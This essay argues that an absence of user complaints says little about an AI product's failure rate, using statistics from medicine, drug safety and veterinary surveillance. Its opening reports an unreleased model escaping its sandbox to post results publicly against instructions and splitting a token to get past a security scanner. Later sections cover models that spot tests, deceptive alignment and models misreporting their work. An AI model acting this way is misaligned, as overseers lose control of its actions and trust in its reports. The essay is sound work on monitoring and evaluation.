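There is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods. On one task, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results. On another task, it split a login token in two to get past a security scanner.

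OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that reviews a whole session rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI didn't have to wait for complaints because it was already monitoring the model.

Another advantage of real use is that models are less likely to take it for a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or ordinary use. It labelled about 99% or more of the test conversations in every set as tests, but only 5% of the real ones. If a model behaves better when it takes a conversation for a test, ordinary use may show how it behaves the rest of the time.

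Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a lack of evidence would count in favour of release even if nobody had looked very hard. OpenAI does say that it may restrict a risky system to trusted users or controlled settings.

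The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that iteration can work if it helps a company find the underlying problem, but that the company has a "time bomb" if it keeps patching symptoms. Silent failures make this more likely. If one cause produces equal numbers of visible and silent failures, and the company patches only the visible ones, complaints will stop while half of the failures continue.

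### Starting with small tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They consider this requirement a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

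The argument works well for the robot because theft is easy to notice, but less well for failures that look like success. Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of tasks, and a firm promotes any system that completes 300 minor tasks without staff noticing a failure. If staff notice 80% of the first system's failures, it has a 9% chance of promotion. If they notice only 1% of the second system's failures, it has a 97% chance. The trial favours the system whose failures are harder to notice, although the two are equally unreliable.

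Epic's sepsis model passed its maker's validation in a similar way, partly because it relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers measured its faults, though Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work.

Small tasks may also differ from large ones in ways that matter. An AI that has correctly paid 10,000 invoices of under $100 each may never have processed a carefully forged invoice for $1 million.

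The hardest case for this argument is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They don't rely on the track record alone, and point out that developers can also examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and add defences outside the system. They have also co-written a proposal for developers to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

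*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that people have already given AI access to consequential decisions, for example in the US armed forces, and that a model that rarely errs can still be dangerous, because a single case could be enough to make it so. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI spreads. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took Grok down, and people went on asking it factual questions when it returned. If people trust a chatbot again that quickly after such a visible failure, they are unlikely to demand a long trial before relying on one that has had no visible failure.

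The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI systems are near human level, but doubts that they will work on much more capable systems. A clean record can't settle this disagreement, because an honest system and a successfully deceptive one would both have clean records.

### How many failures can silence hide?

Medicine has a simple rule for interpreting a clean record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents it to surgeons who report no deaths or complications. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, for example, the risk of death could still be about 3%.

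The rule follows from a calculation. If each operation has a chance p of a complication, the chance of no complications in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

Surgeons usually learn if a patient dies on the operating table. A failure of an AI product enters the company's records only if a user notices it and then reports it. If r is the share of noticed failures that users report, each use has a chance f × d × r of producing a report, where f is again the failure rate and d the detection rate. If N uses have produced none, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that

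f ≤ 3 / (N × d × r)

Suppose a product has been used a million times without a reported failure, and its users notice 20% of failures and report 1% of those they notice. The failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 667. At that rate, the product would have failed about 1,500 times, and users would have noticed about 300 of the failures and reported three on average, which leaves a 5% chance of no reports. Using the same 5% threshold, someone who assumed that users report every failure would have put the upper limit at 3 in a million.

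| Failures that users notice (d) | Noticed failures that they report (r) | Highest failure rate consistent with no reports in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 80% | 10% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 1 in 667 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 33 |
| 0% | Any | No limit |

A reporting rate of 1% may be too low or too high for a particular product. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of its answers. This figure differs from r because it includes praise and because most of the answers may have been fine. Users react more often within the chat, as they did in about a fifth of the failed conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied. A company that reads those reactions can therefore draw stronger conclusions from silence than one that counts only formal reports.

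Some users also find it hard to report a problem. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard". Sharma and colleagues warn that people may be more likely to rate Claude's answers when they are unusually good or bad. If so, a lack of complaints is better evidence against unusually bad answers than against ordinary errors.

Even severe harm often goes unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% reached the national programme that monitors reactions to medicines, although a doctor could hardly overlook such an illness. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of all reactions are reported, and adds that the share may differ between drugs.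 An AI company therefore can't safely assume that another product's reporting rate applies to its own.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that users are equally likely to notice and report each one. Veterinary researchers have a similar problem when they try to show that an infection is absent. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* lists three common assumptions, and notes that they usually don't hold: the test is perfect, every individual is equally likely to be infected, and every individual is equally likely to be tested.

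Clustered failures can make a clean record almost worthless as evidence. Suppose the million uses come from 1,000 firms with 1,000 uses each, and a fault affects either all of a firm's uses or none of them, perhaps because of how the firm formats its documents. If employees notice and report failures independently, an affected firm has an 86% chance of sending at least one report, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 667 to about 1 in 290. But if everyone at a firm checks the AI's work the same way, the whole firm might have a 20% chance of noticing the fault and then a 1% chance of reporting it. In that case, even if the product failed every time at every firm, there would be a 14% chance of no reports.

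Failures can also cluster in time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more within one model's release period than between that model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods. A few months without complaints may therefore be a poor guide to the next few, even if the model's name stays the same.

If the company doesn't know d, it has to use the lowest plausible value. For a kind of failure that users may never notice, that value is zero, so no number of uses without a complaint can set an upper limit on the failure rate.

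Williams and colleagues calculated a more careful limit that doesn't depend on users. They ran an automated search of about 700,000 ChatGPT answers for new types of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 and found none. They assumed that the search would catch any type that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new types. With 95% confidence, this rules out any new type that occurs in more than about one answer in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of one in 233,000.

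The limit is only as reliable as the assumption about the search, and it doesn't cover all uses of ChatGPT. The sample left out business accounts, users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, and all conversations with attached files, such as a request to summarize an uploaded contract.

### Which failures can feedback reveal?

How likely users are to notice and report a failure depends heavily on the kind of failure. Several examples below come from *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which describes how OpenAI used AI models to search for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to work out whether the chatbot had done something wrong.

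| Kind of failure | Example | What users' feedback is likely to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | A chatbot ends eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue | A lot, because many users get annoyed |
| Rare | A chatbot overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs that few people combine | Little until it has hurt someone |
| Immediate | A spreadsheet macro deletes entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells | A lot, because the data has visibly gone |
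| Delayed | A chatbot drafts a will that turns out to be invalid | Nothing while the user is alive |
| Borne by the user | A chatbot promises to work in the background, and the user waits for hours for nothing | A lot, once the user gives up waiting |
| Borne by others | A chatbot polishes a message asking someone for a gift card, which may be part of a romance scam | Little, because the user got what they asked for |
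| Accidental | A chatbot describes the wrong earthquake to someone who has just felt one | A fair amount, if the user knows better |
| Concealed by the system | A model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web | Almost nothing |

Deployment feedback works best on failures like the deleted rows, which harmed the user immediately and which the system did nothing to hide. Sheahan notes that this problem would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint, because the request was ambiguous and the code was correct under one reading of it.

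Feedback can reveal a rare failure if the product has enough users. Suppose a company answers 100 million questions a day and makes a particular mistake once in 10 million answers, or ten times a day. If users notice 20% of these mistakes and report 1% of the ones they notice, the company will receive about one report every 50 days. That delay may be acceptable if the mistake is harmless and somebody recognises the report as important, but not if the first mistake could kill many people. Random sampling doesn't solve this either, since a sample of a million answers has about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

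For delayed harm, the company should count only uses old enough for the harm to have appeared. If a product's use doubles every six months, only a quarter of all its uses happened more than a year ago. Counting every use would then make the N in the formula four times too large for any harm that takes a year to appear.

When other people bear the harm, users have no reason to leave even if they notice every failure. In the subscription example, s, the chance that a user leaves after noticing a failure, can then be zero. Someone running a romance scam may even prefer the chatbot that writes the most persuasive message. The victim has no subscription to cancel and may not know that an AI wrote the message. Sheahan's search found the gift-card case only because the sender's messages sounded distressed, and the post calls this "a fortunate catch".

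Failures that a system conceals are a harder case, because the concealment itself keeps d low. Williams and colleagues found the calculator trick in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. Their grader also labelled 259 answers per 100,000 as misrepresenting the work the model had completed and 207 as lying about its tools. The grader could read the model's private reasoning, which users can't see. But Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent, in which case the grader could miss these failures too.

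### Measuring what nobody reported

The simplest way for a company to estimate how much its users miss is to have experts check a random sample of answers, then look up how many of the wrong ones had drawn a complaint. If experts find 200 wrong answers and users had complained about two of them, d × r is about 1%. With so few complaints, the true figure could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the company would need a larger sample for a good estimate.

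Drug companies can make a similar comparison. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) comes from the drug-safety department of Laboratorios Sophia, a Mexican company. For a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears, it compares the rate of reactions that people reported voluntarily with the rate found in an active surveillance study, both per 10,000 daily doses. The difference estimates under-reporting for each product.

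To measure d separately, a company could plant errors in answers for users who have agreed to take part. If users notice 60 of 500 errors, d is about 12%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. The company would have to correct the errors promptly and couldn't responsibly do this with urgent medical advice. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The main weakness is that a company can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

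Public bodies that look for animal diseases plan for tests that miss some infections. The European Food Safety Authority's *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* explains how a country can show it is free of this cattle disease. The blood test detected 83% of infections in experiments, but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria and 75% to 80% in later field trials. The plan uses a figure of 80%. A country has to test 106 randomly chosen herds to be 95% confident of finding the disease if at least 3.5% of herds have it.

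The formula for AI failures gives almost the same answer. If officials record every positive test, r is 1, and 3/(0.035 × 0.8) is about 107 herds. If the test caught only 59% of infections, the country would need to test about 144 herds. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists several formulas for this kind of problem, all of which allow for an imperfect test.

A company can also estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss, using a method called capture-recapture that biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 1,000 answers. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is about 60:

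Total errors ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about ten of the estimated 60 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If there are another 30 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total is 90, but the estimate is still 60. Two AI models that miss the same kinds of errors would make this problem worse, so a company would do better to pair an AI reviewer with a human expert.

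OpenAI already estimates how often each of its recent models misbehaves by having an AI grader sort roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model into categories. Sheahan tested AI judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. The more capable judges found more of the problems while avoiding false alarms, which suggests that this kind of monitoring will improve as models do. However, a grader from the same family as the model it grades may have learned some of the same falsehoods.

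AI judges may also lack information that only the user has, such as what the user wanted the spreadsheet macro to delete. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) supports this concern. It used an AI model to revise answers, sometimes with the user's feedback and sometimes with only the conversation, and concluded that the feedback contains information LLMs cannot detect. A company therefore needs evidence from both users and AI judges, because they miss different things.

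To detect delayed harm, a company has to check users' results later. It could ask a random sample of people who sought legal advice how their cases ended, or test code six months after users accepted it. It would also need a comparison group, since people with weak cases often lose even with good advice. It could, for example, assign users at random to two versions of the product and compare their results.

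To find harm to people who never used the product, someone has to follow up with them. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with AI could interview a random sample of those the AI rejected and see how many the employer would have wanted to hire.
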